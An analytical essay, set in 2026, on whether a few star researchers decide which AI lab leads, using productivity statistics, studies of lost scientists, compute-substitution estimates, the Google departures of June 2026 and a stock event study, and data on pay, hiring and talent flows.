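On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely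 exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

The draft could stop a Chinese company from selling a private training method abroad or transferring it to a foreign branch. It would be much harder to enforce against a researcher who knows the method and emigrates, which may be one reason for the travel restrictions. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

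## Whether a few researchers decide who leads

A travel ban or a year of paid leave is worthwhile only if the person it holds back makes a large difference. Many people in AI think some researchers do. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which maps the links between the people and organisations behind large language models, argues that the staff of frontier labs are not interchangeable. It describes a small, dense network and traces nearly every important model through OpenAI, which drew much of its talent from Google Brain, Google's former AI research group. But the map only shows who was there when the advances happened, and the same advances might have happened without them.

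### Why research output is so unequal

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors listed in *Chemical Abstracts*. According to *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the textbook *The Science of Science*, the number of authors with N papers was roughly proportional to 1/N². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two and one had ten. Statisticians call this kind of distribution heavy-tailed, because a few cases account for a large part of the total.

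William Shockley, who co-invented the transistor, later found similar inequality among the staff of American national laboratories and suggested a reason for it. To publish a paper, a scientist has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write well, learn from criticism, persist in submitting the paper and make the changes that referees want. If p₁ to p₈ are the chances of clearing these eight hurdles, output is proportional to

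p₁ × p₂ × ... × p₈.

If a researcher's output is the product of their skill at eight steps, someone who is 50% better than a colleague at every step produces 1.5^8, or about 26 times as much. Someone who is half as good at just one step, and equal at the rest, produces half as much.

Teams weaken this effect because different people can clear different hurdles. A researcher who chooses problems brilliantly but writes poor code is held back much less if a colleague or an AI agent writes the code.

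The Pareto distribution is a convenient way to calculate how concentrated output can get. In it, the fraction of people who produce more than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), and the top fraction q of people produce a share

S = q^(1 − 1/α)

of the total. If α is 1.5, the top 1% produce 0.01^(1/3), or about 22%. If α is 1.16, they produce about 53%. Lotka's rule corresponds to α = 1, at which the formula would give the top 1% everything. Nobody can write infinitely many papers, so the rule must break down for the most prolific authors.

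Shockley's model leads to a lognormal distribution instead, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. Telling the two distributions apart takes a lot of data, more than Lotka had.

### Why a large share does not make someone irreplaceable

Suppose that 256 equally skilled researchers each toss a coin at each of Shockley's eight hurdles, and that every head multiplies their output by 1.5. On average, one of them will get eight heads and produce five times as much as the typical researcher. This person will seem exceptionally talented but has no better chance than anyone else of doing well on the next project.

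Luck can also turn into a lasting advantage. A lab may give the lucky researcher more chips and better colleagues, which will improve their next results. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) points out that citations can work the same way. If everyone cites the paper that already has the most citations, the counts become very unequal even when researchers have similar ability.

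*Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, by Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, links each shape of distribution to a different process that could have produced it. The shape narrows the possible causes, but probably not enough here, because skills that multiply, lucky breaks that multiply and resources that grow with past success can all produce something close to a lognormal curve.

Credit for teamwork also distorts the figures. Some laboratory technicians have their names on more than a hundred papers, although few people would credit them with the ideas. In an AI lab, a manager may get credit for a whole team's model, while the engineer who made the training run work gets none.

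Even if skill explained all the differences, a lab that lost its best researcher would still have its second best. If abilities follow a Pareto distribution and the lab's staff are independent draws from it, the chance that the best person is more than r times as good as the next is

r^(−α),

however many people work there. The median ratio is 2^(1/α), which is 1.6 when α is 1.5 and 1.8 when α is 1.16. So even in a field where the top 1% do half the work, the runner-up is usually more than half as good as the star. In about 7% of labs, though, the star would be more than ten times as good, and such a lab would have a real problem.

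### What happens when scientists disappear

People often leave when a project has finished or a lab is already in trouble, so comparing labs before and after a resignation is a poor test of a researcher's importance. Economists have instead studied losses of researchers that were unrelated to how the research was going.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) followed the collaborators of 112 academic stars who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% on average and did not recover. Closeness in ideas mattered more than working in the same place. *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, 2026) also used the sudden deaths of eminent life scientists, and found that high-quality output fell significantly only among collaborators whose work was intellectually close to the star's.

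If a frontier lab lost a star and everyone who remained worked 8% more slowly, the lab would be about a month behind after a year. This estimate leaves out the star's own work, which could easily matter more. It also leaves out that a researcher who leaves, unlike a scientist who dies, may join a rival and speed it up. If the rival became 8% faster, the gap between the two labs would change by about two months in a year.

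Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) compared the subfields of eminent life scientists who died prematurely with similar subfields that had not lost a star. According to Inside Higher Ed, the study covered 452 deaths between 1975 and 2003. Collaborators published less in the affected subfields, but other scientists published markedly more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Many of these newcomers came from other fields and drew on different literature. In the working-paper version, Azoulay and his colleagues concluded that stars tend to keep control of their fields "a bit too long".

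An AI lab can't count on this kind of renewal, because outsiders can't build on methods they have never seen. The newcomers would have to be current staff or new hires. Still, a star who controls a large share of a lab's chips may be keeping them from colleagues with better ideas, so the lab could gain something when that person leaves.

Nazi Germany's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists comes closer to a lab losing part of its staff. Some university departments lost many people and others lost none. Later, Allied bombs destroyed some science buildings and spared others, largely by chance. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses both events to compare the value of people and buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted. Losing 10% of its buildings cut output by 0.05 standard deviations,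 and the department later recovered. Losing star scientists did much more damage, which Waldinger attributes to how they attract other good scientists.

The finding about buildings does not show that people matter four times as much as compute, because chips may be harder to replace. *The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) explains that ordinary laboratories and basic equipment are easy to replace because anyone can buy them. A frontier lab that lost a tenth of its chips might wait a long time for more, and could run fewer experiments in the meantime. German departments also had far more trouble replacing staff under the Nazis than an American lab has today. Researchers everywhere like to work with people they admire, so the finding about recruitment probably carries over best, and a lab that loses one researcher could lose several.

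### How much "research taste" is worth

People who think a few researchers decide the race usually have research taste in mind. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, defines this as being good at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring research taste in language models, describes it as a multiplier on compute. For example, if one in five of a researcher's experiments gives a useful result, that researcher needs half as much compute for the same results as a colleague whose rate is one in ten.

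*TasteVal* (2026), which measures the taste of AI systems against human experts, adds that a researcher who can predict an experiment's outcome doesn't need to run it. Someone who could reliably predict 60% of the outcomes in a research plan would have to run only the other 40%, which is like having 2.5 times the compute.

The most direct estimate of how much researchers differ comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), for which Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed only eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the friend's company were as good as the best researcher there rather than the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. For research taste alone, it was 3.25 times.

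Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an actual lab sits halfway between these two companies: it would be 2.5 times as fast if all its staff were copies of the best, and it is already 2.5 times as fast as the all-median company. If so, a lab that replaced every above-median researcher with a median one would do only about five months' worth of research in the first year, and so lose about seven months of progress. That is a big loss, but it comes from replacing half the staff, and the survey did not ask what happens when one or two people leave.

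The forecasters' later model implies that taste is not very concentrated. It assumes that taste is lognormally distributed and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times as much as the median researcher. Under these assumptions, the top 1% have only about 3% of a lab's total taste, compared with 22% in the milder Pareto example. However, the model averages taste over all staff, and a research director whose choices bind hundreds of people surely has more influence than an average gives them.

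We can also judge how special anyone's taste is by checking how often good researchers disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton built TASTE, a benchmark in which experienced AI safety researchers judged research proposals written by models. They estimate that such researchers would pick the preferred proposal in 77% of 92 pairs. Frontier models scored between 41% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic also reports 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

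If these figures hold for work on capabilities, a competent successor would make the same choice as a departed star about four times out of five, but the star may have earned their reputation on the choices where the two would differ. Agreement isn't the same as being right, and an idea that everyone likes gives little lead because rivals will like it too. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests how well AI agents anticipate the topics and methods that researchers later choose, acknowledges the same limitation. A researcher who saw what everyone else had missed would do badly on that test.

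AI may eventually narrow the differences between labs' researchers. On *TasteVal*'s test of predicting experimental scores, models have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030. Until then, automating the easier work could make the best people more valuable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that if AI agents can do only part of the research, a shortage of people for the rest could slow the whole effort.

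### Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

A lab with excellent researchers and few chips can lead only if researchers can replace chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a lab that is short of one can largely compensate with more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute limits how much extra researchers can help, until at zero they are useless without extra compute.

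Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and labour L into a total research effort F:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight on compute. With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, the value of σ makes an enormous difference:

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour |
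|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their simpler equation relates each lab's research compute per employee to wages relative to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the labs bought far more of it per employee. The equation therefore gives a σ of 2.58, so people and compute look like strong substitutes.

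Whitfill and Wu's alternative equation counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers need larger experiments to learn about larger frontier models, so the equation divides research compute by training compute to get the number of such experiments a lab can run. The cost of one experiment rose faster than wages, yet labs spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that people could not replace the experiments. With this equation, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

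| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The last of these checks calculates compute prices differently, and even the raw-compute estimate then falls just below 1, in the range for complements. Whitfill and Wu describe the checks as qualitatively similar, but this result is qualitatively different.

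A bigger weakness in the data is that labs do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assume it is always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the frontier-experiments version, this puts training compute on both sides of the equation, where it cancels out. The estimate then reflects only changes in headcount, and it would probably be low whatever the true value. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version could be badly wrong. The headcounts also include sales and operations staff.

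Surveys tend to suggest that compute is a serious constraint. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite one in which five current or former lab employees imagined having 30 copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. That is 900 times the labour, but the employees expected overall AI progress to be only about five times as fast, with answers ranging from 1.5 to 20 times. In another poll, six AI safety researchers guessed that with a tenth of their compute they would work at 60% of their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for frontier researchers, who rely more on compute.

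Combined with the 6.25-fold difference between the best and median companies, this last guess implies that the all-best company would keep up with an all-median one that had a hundred times its compute. Two tenfold cuts in compute would leave the all-best company at 40% of 40%, or 16%, of its speed, and 6.25 times 16% is 1. Their guess for a thirtyfold cut, about 22% of full speed, is slightly more pessimistic and lowers the hundredfold figure to about sixtyfold. Both figures rest on the opinions of just 14 people, and no lab could hire only the best.

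These results concern different things, though they seem to conflict. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as alike, so in their equation a great researcher is worth several ordinary ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) disputes this kind of assumption and suggests that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If taste multiplies compute, it belongs with compute (K) in the equation rather than with labour (L). When σ is close to zero and compute is scarce, hiring more ordinary researchers achieves nothing, but doubling the value of each experiment doubles the research effort.

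Whitfill and Wu also include a factor x for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of frontier scale are good enough, x is 1,000. They hold x constant, but this skill may well differ between people. A researcher who could get reliable answers from experiments a tenth of the usual size would let their lab run ten times as many experiments with the same compute. This skill would have been very useful to OPT-175B's engineers, who found many problems hard to reproduce at smaller scales.

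### Telling an irreplaceable person from a well-placed one

If a researcher is irreplaceable, they should keep getting good results at a new employer, and their old lab should stop getting them even after it gives their chips and team to a capable successor. If their success came only from their position, the successor should do about as well. Departures such as those from Google in 2026 are only weak evidence, because the researchers chose when to leave and usually got generous resources from their new employers.

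Where a researcher used to work also affects what they bring to a new employer. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) used job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI workers' moves between American companies. It found that companies gained more in productivity and innovation when they hired from flat, lean firms. This suggests that some of what looks like individual talent comes from the previous workplace, though such firms may also attract better people.

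Absences that nobody timed to suit the research, such as those caused by illness or a refused visa, would be more informative. DeepMind's paid non-competes could also help, because they keep a researcher out of both DeepMind and the rival lab for six months or a year. Any slowdown at DeepMind would therefore show up before the rival had gained anything.

A lab could learn most by asking its researchers to rank proposed experiments and predict the results, then running a random selection with equal compute, including some that its star researchers had rejected. Labs normally run what their stars recommend, so nobody finds out what the rejected ideas would have achieved. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) did something similar with AI agents, using a separate system to attempt all 415 experiments they proposed, including those they ranked last. The agents' top-ranked experiments did better than random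 picks, but there was no clear evidence that they did better than the experiment each agent had written down first.

Comparing researchers by how often their experiments succeed would take years. If 30% of a star researcher's experiments succeed and 20% of a colleague's do, a lab would need about 290 experiments from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If each ran one experiment a week, that would take more than five years.

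## What pay, hiring and departures reveal about a lab

Outsiders can't run such a test, but they can see some of what labs pay for researchers, which jobs they advertise and who leaves for a rival. If a lab had a valuable private method, its rivals should bid for the people who know it, and researchers elsewhere should want to join it. Each of these signs can also have a more ordinary cause.

| Signal | What it could show | What else could cause it |
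|---|---|---|
| A very large offer | The buyer thinks the researcher has rare skill or knows a valuable method | Plenty of cash, a high share price, a second bidder |
| A departure for a rival | The researcher thinks the rival has better methods or prospects | Pay, chips, health, ethics, a coming stock listing |
| A fall in the share price | Investors expect the loss to reduce profits | Other news on the same day |
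| A cluster of job adverts | The lab is starting or expanding a line of work | Replacing people who left |
| More people moving one way than the other | Researchers prefer one lab | Differences in the labs' size and speed of hiring |

### What an offer shows

A lab can offer a researcher an enormous sum without believing that one person will decide the AI race. If it spends K a year on compute and expects the researcher to make that compute more productive by a fraction d, the researcher is worth about d × K a year. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of almost $40 billion. Someone who made those resources 0.25% more productive would be worth about $100 million a year. The same person would be worth a tenth as much to a lab with a tenth of the compute, so offers can rise across the industry simply because labs are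 buying more chips.

Pay also depends on competition between employers. A company that outbids others for a researcher has to pay only slightly more than the runner-up would have, so the offer is mainly evidence of what the runner-up thought the researcher was worth. Pay can therefore jump when another rich company starts hiring, even though the researchers are no better than before. The winner is also quite likely to be the company that most overestimated the researcher.

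The best-known deal concerns Noam Shazeer, who left Google in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI with Daniel De Freitas. Google brought both back in August 2024. Kim (2026), in *Alphabet shares tumble 5% as Google loses two key AI researchers*, says Google invested about $2.7 billion to get Shazeer. The deal also gave Google a licence to Character.AI's technology and other members of its staff, so the $2.7 billion was not Shazeer's salary. The sum was modest by the standards of AI spending. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2.7 billion every five days, according to Associated Press' *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026).

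The figures for Meta's hiring drive in 2025 are less reliable, because most come from rivals or unnamed sources. In June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few people in senior roles could get that much. In August The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had turned down a Meta package that might be worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. According to the report, the package would have reached that value only with top bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price. Meta called the description of the offer inaccurate.

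The most reliable figure from Meta's hiring campaign is the $14.3 billion it invested in Scale AI, a data-labelling company whose chief, Alexandr Wang, then took charge of Meta's new superintelligence group. But that money bought 49% of the company, so it gives only a loose upper limit on what Meta thought Wang was worth.

Ordinary salaries cover many more people than exceptional pay packages do. In a note to its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI puts junior research scientists' salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn ¥50,000–100,000 a month, paid 14 times a year, or $100,000–200,000 annually. Epoch concludes that the American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for purchasing power.

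Those figures don't quite support that conclusion. At market exchange rates, the American salary is 1.75 to 3.5 times DeepSeek's. If living in China costs about half as much, the ratio falls to between 0.9 and 1.75, and some juniors at DeepSeek are as well off as their American counterparts. Shares in OpenAI or Anthropic could widen the gap. It is still reasonable to guess, as Epoch AI does, that pay helps explain why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But pay is weak evidence of whose methods are better.

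### The Google departures of June 2026

On 17 June 2026 Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, announced that he was moving to OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who led AlphaFold's development and shared a Nobel Prize for it, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years. On Monday 22 June Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 7% and closed 5.08% lower. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said the two exits made people worry that Google was "losing the war for talent", according to Quartz.

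Kim puts the loss in market value at $225 billion, while IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals* puts it at $264 billion. The larger figure probably comes from a share price earlier in the day. Quartz reported the shares down 5.9% at one point, which would be a loss of about $261 billion. Even the smaller figure is 83 times what Google reportedly paid in the Character.AI deal.

A researcher may change labs because of inside knowledge about them, but there are many other reasons to move. Axios reports that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a possible stock listing, while others want more compute or more influence over what a lab builds. Some expect AI to automate much of their work and want to sell their skills while those skills are scarce. A source told Axios that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worried about people joining for the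 money. Ethics can matter too. Several Google employees have said publicly that they resigned over an April deal that lets the Pentagon use the company's technology, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

Alphabet's shareholders still benefit from some of what Jumper took to Anthropic, because Alphabet owns part of Anthropic and, as Morningstar's *Alphabet* points out, sells it compute. Morningstar kept its fair value estimate for Alphabet at $433 a share after the departures, because Alphabet still had its own chips, cloud business and popular products.

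### What else happened on 22 June

American markets had been closed on the Friday, so Monday's prices took in three days of news, as KRMG's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 6/22/2026* (2026) notes. Several other things could have moved Alphabet's shares:

- SpaceX fell 16.4% after confirming its first bond sale. Alphabet owns about 5% of it, according to Kaohoon International's *Alphabet Sinks 5% Following AI Talent Loss and SpaceX Investment Decline*.
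- Traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise by the end of the year at nearly 90%, up from 57% a week earlier, according to WDBO's *US stocks drift after oil prices ease and Big Tech stocks fall* (2026). Higher rates hurt expensive shares most.
- Investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off. A strategist in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026) described the large cloud companies' returns on it as extremely low.
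- In an interview published on Sunday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that AI was becoming a commodity and that customers should rely less on the dominant providers.

Oil prices also fell after talks between the United States and Iran, which probably helped the rest of the market.

The SpaceX stake explains little of the $225 billion. If SpaceX was worth $2 trillion before the fall, Alphabet's share of the loss was 5% × 16.4% × $2 trillion, or about $16 billion, which is 7% of the total. The other items are harder to separate because they affected many technology companies at once.

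### How an event study would separate the causes

Economists use an event study to estimate how much of a price change came from one piece of news. They first take perhaps 200 ordinary trading days before the news and fit the equation

R = α + β × R_m + ε,

where R is the share's daily return, R_m is the return on a benchmark such as the S&P 500, β measures how strongly the share moves with the benchmark, and ε is the part that the benchmark doesn't explain. On the day of the news, the abnormal return is

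AR = R − (α + β × R_m).

If AR is much larger than the usual size of ε, the news probably had an effect.

A rough version uses an α of zero and a β of one. Each percentage point of Alphabet's fall was worth about $44 billion. The peers' figures come from *US Stocks Close Mixed Pressured by Megacaps* (Couto, 2026).

| Benchmark | Its change | Alphabet's abnormal return | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
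| S&P 500 | −0.4% | −4.7% | −$209 billion |
| Nasdaq composite | −1.3% | −3.8% | −$167 billion |
| Average of Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | −3.4% | −1.6% | −$73 billion |
| Amazon alone | −4.4% | −0.7% | −$30 billion |

The choice of benchmark changes the answer sevenfold. If ε has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the fall relative to the S&P 500 is about three standard deviations, which is very unusual. The fall relative to the three peers is only 1.1 standard deviations, and a gap that large would occur on more than a quarter of ordinary days.

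The peers are probably the better benchmark, because they faced the same worries about rates and AI spending. An investor quoted in Reuters' *S&P 500, Nasdaq close lower, dragged by Alphabet and megacap tech* (2026) said the group tends to trade together from day to day. But this means bad news about Google may have frightened people into selling Amazon, in which case subtracting Amazon's fall removes part of the effect. On the other hand, Amazon owns part of Anthropic and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so a simple transfer of talent should have helped Amazon and Microsoft, and both fell.

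The dates are another problem, because investors had all of Thursday 18 June to react to Shazeer's announcement. A proper study would measure that reaction separately and use Monday only for Jumper. Morningstar puts Alphabet's fall over the week at just over 5%, about the same as Monday's fall alone. If that week began with Shazeer's announcement, investors hardly reacted until Jumper left too. That would be strange if the price reflected the loss of know-how about Gemini, since Shazeer, not Jumper, helped lead it.

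Investors may instead have treated the second departure as evidence that something was wrong at Google. In that case, the fall in the share price doesn't measure what the two researchers contributed.

### What Gemini's later results add

Google was having trouble with its models before the summer's departures, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (Cai) reports that the company had planned to launch the flagship version of its latest Gemini model in June but still had not done so by 5 August. The departures may therefore have been a symptom of the delays more than a cause.

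On 5 August, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind, and Google's veteran engineer Jeff Dean left to start a company that aims to automate scientific discovery. Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat joined Dean as co-founders, according to *Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits* (2026). But SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reports that Google is investing in the new company, so Google may keep some of the benefit of their work.

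Google's models did well later that year. On 28 October, when only selected users had access to Gemini 4 Carbon, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its general index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, 2026). In November it ranked Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Anyone who concluded in June that Google was dropping out of the race was wrong, at least for 2026.

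These results don't show that Google could do without the people it lost. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis named Gemini 4 among the models the company was making progress on in his note to staff announcing his change of role. That was only seven weeks after Shazeer's announcement, so Shazeer had probably worked on Gemini 4 or on methods used in it. The models Google designs from 2027 will be a better test, though by then it will also have hired new people and bought more chips.

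The share price was an even worse guide to the quality of Google's models:

| Date in 2026 | Fall in Alphabet's shares | Main news about the company |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 5.1% | Shazeer and Jumper leave |
| 23 July | Nearly 7% | Record profit, but negative cash flow |
| 5 August | 4–5% | Hassabis changes role and Dean leaves |
| 29 October | 12.6% | Weak growth and heavy spending |

Alphabet's worst day ever came one day after Carbon reached first place. In July, the shares fell further over cash flow than they had over the two researchers, even though Alphabet had just reported a quarterly profit of $112 billion, 69% of which came from paper gains on its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Investors price all of Alphabet's future profits, which depend only partly on the quality of its research.

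### Meta and Thinking Machines

Meta is the clearest test of whether a company can reach the frontier by hiring. It formed its superintelligence group in mid-2025, after the disappointing release of Llama 4, and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere. It also hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, the start-up Ilya Sutskever founded. Axios reports that several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI.

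The group released its first model, Muse Spark, about nine months after it was formed. That speed suggests that the remaining recruits could work together well enough to build a competitive model. But no Meta model was in the top three when Artificial Analysis ranked Neon in November 2026. Meta had also been buying chips on an enormous scale, so nobody can say how much worse Muse Spark would have been if the old staff had built it with the new chips.

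Thinking Machines Lab had the opposite problem. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded it with well-known researchers, and it raised about $2 billion in 2025. Tulloch left for Meta that October, though he had reportedly refused the earlier package. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and in July Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year.

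Weng said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. The Information soon reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. Her health may explain why she left, and her choice of OpenAI may show where she thought that research would go best. A dataset that records only the move would not separate her reason for leaving from her reason for choosing OpenAI.

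Four departures matter more at a young start-up than at Meta. A large company can lose several top researchers and still have hundreds of people who know how its training system works, whereas a start-up may have only one person who understands a given part of its system. Axios adds that frequent exits interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay.

### What job adverts reveal

Most hiring involves people who never make the news. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job adverts, and a separate database that includes AI companies' staff numbers. The archive is useful because companies remove old adverts from their own sites.

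Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed the job adverts open in early March. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The share in sales and related jobs had grown over a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

Research jobs can fall as a share of a lab's adverts simply because the lab is advertising more jobs of other kinds, so the fall doesn't show that the labs were losing interest in research. OpenAI's 21 roles in chip design were 3% of its list, which implies about 700 adverts in total, of which about 50, or 7%, were for research. If it had also advertised 50 research jobs a year earlier, when the list was perhaps 400 long, their share would have been 12.5%.

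The wording of job adverts can be more informative than the number of adverts. Anthropic wanted people to build realistic, long-running environments for reinforcement learning, while OpenAI was hiring for a team that uses self-play, simulators and synthetic feedback. This shows rivals where each lab expects progress, but not which techniques work. The adverts are clearer about compute. OpenAI was designing its own chips, while Anthropic had no such project and wanted people to oversee data centres that other firms build.

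Epoch AI used the same approach on 1,604 job adverts from Chinese AI companies. It found that DeepSeek was advertising a job running a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and saw signs that Moonshot was combining rented cloud computing with its own data centres. Again, the adverts were most useful for finding chips, which outsiders can already count in other ways.

Denain and Hutcheson warn that one job advert can lead to ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. Labs also don't recruit someone like Shazeer through a careers page, so the archive misses the hires that people argue about most.

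### Counting who moves where

Other analysts use online professional profiles to estimate how long people stay at a lab and where they go next. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, published the best-known figures in 2025. It estimated that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way.

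High retention could mean that researchers think their lab is ahead, or that they are waiting to sell their shares. If many people leave Anthropic after a stock listing, its retention will fall even if its methods are as good as ever. Dismissals also lower retention, and a profile rarely shows whether someone resigned or was dismissed. Meta, for example, cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025.

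Flows between labs need an adjustment for size. Suppose that 40 people move from lab A to lab B in a year and five move from B to A, a ratio of 8 to 1. A has 2,000 technical staff and B has 500, so A has four times as many people who could leave. B also hires 400 people that year and A hires only 200, so B has twice as many openings. With F for the number of moves, N for the staff of the lab they leave and H for the total hires of the lab they join, the adjusted ratio is

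(F_AB / (N_A × H_B)) / (F_BA / (N_B × H_A)) = (40 / 800,000) / (5 / 100,000) = 1.

After these adjustments, the apparent preference for B disappears. The result is also imprecise, because only five people moved from B to A. The 95% interval from chance alone is about 3 to 26 for the raw ratio and about 0.4 to 3.3 for the adjusted ratio.

Adjusting for hiring can overcorrect, though. If B hires easily because researchers admire its work, dividing by its hires removes part of the preference the analyst wants to measure. It is safer to report the ratio both with and without the adjustment.

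Missing profiles can change the answer again. Suppose that 80% of people who join B update their profiles, but only 50% of those who join A do, perhaps because A is more secretive. The true numbers are then 50 and 10, and the adjusted ratio falls from 1 to 0.63. If profiles also show only half of A's staff, the analyst will think A has 1,000 people and get twice the correct ratio. Paid non-competes can also delay updates, since a researcher may not list a new employer until months after leaving the old one.

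Seniority can reverse the result. If the 40 people who left A were junior engineers and the five who left B led research teams, A may have gained more know-how even though the count favours B. Counting each team leader as ten junior engineers changes the ratio from 8:1 to 40:50, but the weight of ten is itself an assumption about how much more a leading researcher is worth than a junior one.

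## What papers, citations and career records reveal

Online profiles depend on people keeping them up to date. Papers are a more reliable record because each one lists its authors and where they worked at the time. To count talent from papers, analysts choose a set, list the authors, and trace where each one studied and worked. The country that ranks first can depend on which papers they choose.

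### How the choice of papers changes the ranking

The best-known count of AI talent is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute. It covers authors at NeurIPS, a selective AI conference that accepted about a quarter of submitted papers in 2022. According to *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, MacroPolo's staff picked 186 of the 2,671 accepted papers at random and looked up their 867 authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages. They used the country of an author's first degree as a rough guide to origin. The earlier edition covered 175 papers from 2019, with 675 authors.

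Between the two editions, the share of authors with a first degree from China rose from 29% to 47%. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that the share working at American institutions fell from 59% to 42% over the same period, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%.

MacroPolo gives a margin of error of seven percentage points, which matches a calculation from the number of papers:

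1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 186) × √(1 − 186/2,671) = 0.069.

Papers are a sensible unit here because co-authors often work at the same place, so 867 authors give less information than 867 people picked independently. Changes of 17 or 18 points are too large to be due to chance.

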